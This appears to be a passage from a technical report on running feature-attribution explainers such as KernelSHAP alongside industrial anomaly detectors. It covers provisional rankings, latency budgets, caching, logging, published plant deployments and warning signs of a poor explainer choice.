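A system can show a fast ranking immediately and add Shapley values when they are ready. This is unnecessary in the reference case, where KernelSHAP takes 2.2 seconds. But if the model took 10 milliseconds per row, ranking by masking would take half a second, and estimating Shapley values from 170 joining orders would take 87 seconds. With a 3-minute limit, the operator could use both.

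The first ranking needs a "provisional" label and the system needs a rule for when the two disagree:

- If the same sensor leads both rankings, remove the label.
- If the leaders differ but their Shapley values are within two standard errors of each other, show them as tied.
- If the Shapley values clearly separate them, put the Shapley leader first, keep the earlier leader on the list, and notify the operator of the change.

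The Shapley ranking goes first because it is based on more combinations of sensors and so usually describes the model better. The top sensor from the earlier ranking also stays on the list, since the ranking that better describes the model does not always identify the faulty part.

The two experiments suggested earlier for missed faults can often show why the rankings disagree, using about 200 model rows. If the score changes only when the disputed sensor's alarm reading is put into normal rows, masking probably ranked that sensor too low.

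*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) tested a related design that runs the slow stage only when the fast one seems unreliable. A trained network explains every row, and a separate measure estimates how wrong each explanation is likely to be. One such measure is how much the attributions differ among 20 copies of the network trained with different random seeds. The system then computes sampled Shapley values for the rows with the least certain explanations.

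On income data with 12 features, the more certain half of the explanations had a mean squared error of less than 0.003, compared with 0.014 for all explanations. The difference was smaller on news data with 58 features, which is closer to the number in the reference plant. There, the error was 0.025 for the more certain half and 0.032 for all explanations. None of the four data sets came from industry.

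Their results also show that the slower stage can be less accurate. On the news data, the Shapley stage used only 32 model evaluations per explanation, and replacing the network's attributions with these rough estimates increased the error. A weighted average of the two reduced it. The Shapley stage should therefore take precedence only if it has enough samples. Averaging also requires both methods to use the same units, which rules out AcME-AD.

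### Running the explainer

**Explaining only alarms.** A monitor that scores one row a second produces 86,400 scores a day. Explaining them all at 2.2 seconds each would take 53 hours of computing, while explaining one alarm every ten minutes takes about five minutes a day. AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression* describes a SageMaker Clarify setting that explains only the records that meet a condition the user writes, such as a probability above 0.5. The service checks each record separately, so an alarm that lasts 20 minutes would produce 1,200 explanations. To avoid this, the plant's own software should request an explanation when the score first crosses the threshold, and again only if the situation changes.

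The system can cache the model's average score over the background data, because it is the same for every alarm. This saves only 100 of KernelSHAP's 215,200 rows, since nearly all the others contain readings from the new alarm. Keeping the model and background data loaded in memory is likely to save more time. The system must recompute the cached average whenever the model or the background data changes. Otherwise, KernelSHAP will force the attributions to add up to the wrong total.

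One KernelSHAP explanation has enough rows to keep a graphics card busy, but masking's 53 rows may not be enough. During an alarm flood, the system can combine the rows from several alarms into one batch. In the cloud, Clarify's requests also have a time limit, and AWS warns that an explanation with too many rows may not finish within it.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN Project, suggests running explainers that need a lot of computing as separate services. A backlog of explanations then can't delay the monitoring model. The plant also needs to set a queue length at which it switches to a faster explainer. With a 30-second limit and one KernelSHAP worker, the explanation for a new alarm will miss the limit if 13 others are ahead of it. SHEP could explain all 14 alarms in about 1.5 seconds.

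The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise plants to test AI systems for latency before using them in production, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, 2025). They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. If the explainer runs outside the network, the transfer time counts towards the latency limit.

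**Log enough to repeat the explanation.** The agencies recommend recording timestamps, inputs and outputs. For an explainer, a useful log includes:

- the alarm row or window and its score
- the versions of the model, the explainer and the software library
- the background data, number of coalitions and random seed
- the attributions, the baseline and any provisional ranking
- the times of the alarm, the finished explanation, its display and the operator's first action
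- the cause that maintenance staff later confirm

As confirmed causes accumulate, the plant can use them to test localisation accuracy on its own faults. Cummins and colleagues describe one project, apparently on gas compressors, that checked the features SHAP ranked as important against the reports for each fault.

### Documented deployments

Few publications report how long explanations take in a working plant. Most timings, including those for SWaT and PIADE, come from researchers running recorded data on their own computers. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, who work for the automation company Yokogawa, leave live integration and latency tests to future work.

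The EXPLAIN project got closer to real use. ITEA, its parent research programme, lists four prototypes at technology readiness level 6 or above, meaning developers have demonstrated them in a realistic environment. One partner now sells a vibration monitoring product, and a visual inspection tool is in internal use. These are signs of adoption, but they don't show how fast or accurate the explanations are.

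In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, a study from the project, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit at the Boxberg power plant in Germany and interviewed five operators about it. The operators gave their highest rating to a chart showing how much each signal contributed to an anomaly. They said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault.

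The detector is an autoencoder, and that chart adds up its reconstruction errors for each sensor instead of using SHAP. The system has already calculated these errors to get the anomaly score. Five short interviews can't show whether the chart leads operators to the right part, but they suggest that a ranking that takes little computation can be useful. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control.

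### Signs of a bad choice

**The queue keeps growing.** One worker that takes 2.2 seconds per explanation can handle at most 27 alarms a minute. A queue that grows during an alarm flood and then empties may be acceptable if urgent explanations still arrive in time. If the queue grows during normal operation, the model may have slowed after an update, or the system may be explaining the same alarm repeatedly.

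**The top sensors change between identical alarms.** The plant can look for the cause by keeping a fixed set of 20 past alarms and explaining them again every night, which takes 44 seconds in the reference case. If the top sensors change while the model and background data stay the same, the explainer needs more samples or the display should show ties. If the changes begin after an update, engineers should check the new model or background data before operators rely on the explanations.

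The log shows how often explanations arrive after the operator has acted. The explainer may be too slow, or the time limit may be too long because experienced operators find the cause sooner than the engineers assumed. A faster explainer helps only if operators would use it, so it is worth asking them before switching to one.

**The same sensor leads almost every list.** That sensor may fail often, or the model may depend heavily on its reading regardless of the fault. Comparing the lists with the confirmed causes will show which is happening.

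**Operators stop opening the explanations.** The EXPLAIN guidebook notes that operators often do not distinguish the AI model from its explainer, so a few bad explanations may make them distrust good alarms. Separate buttons for "false alarm" and "wrong explanation" would help engineers tell whether to fix the model or the explainer.
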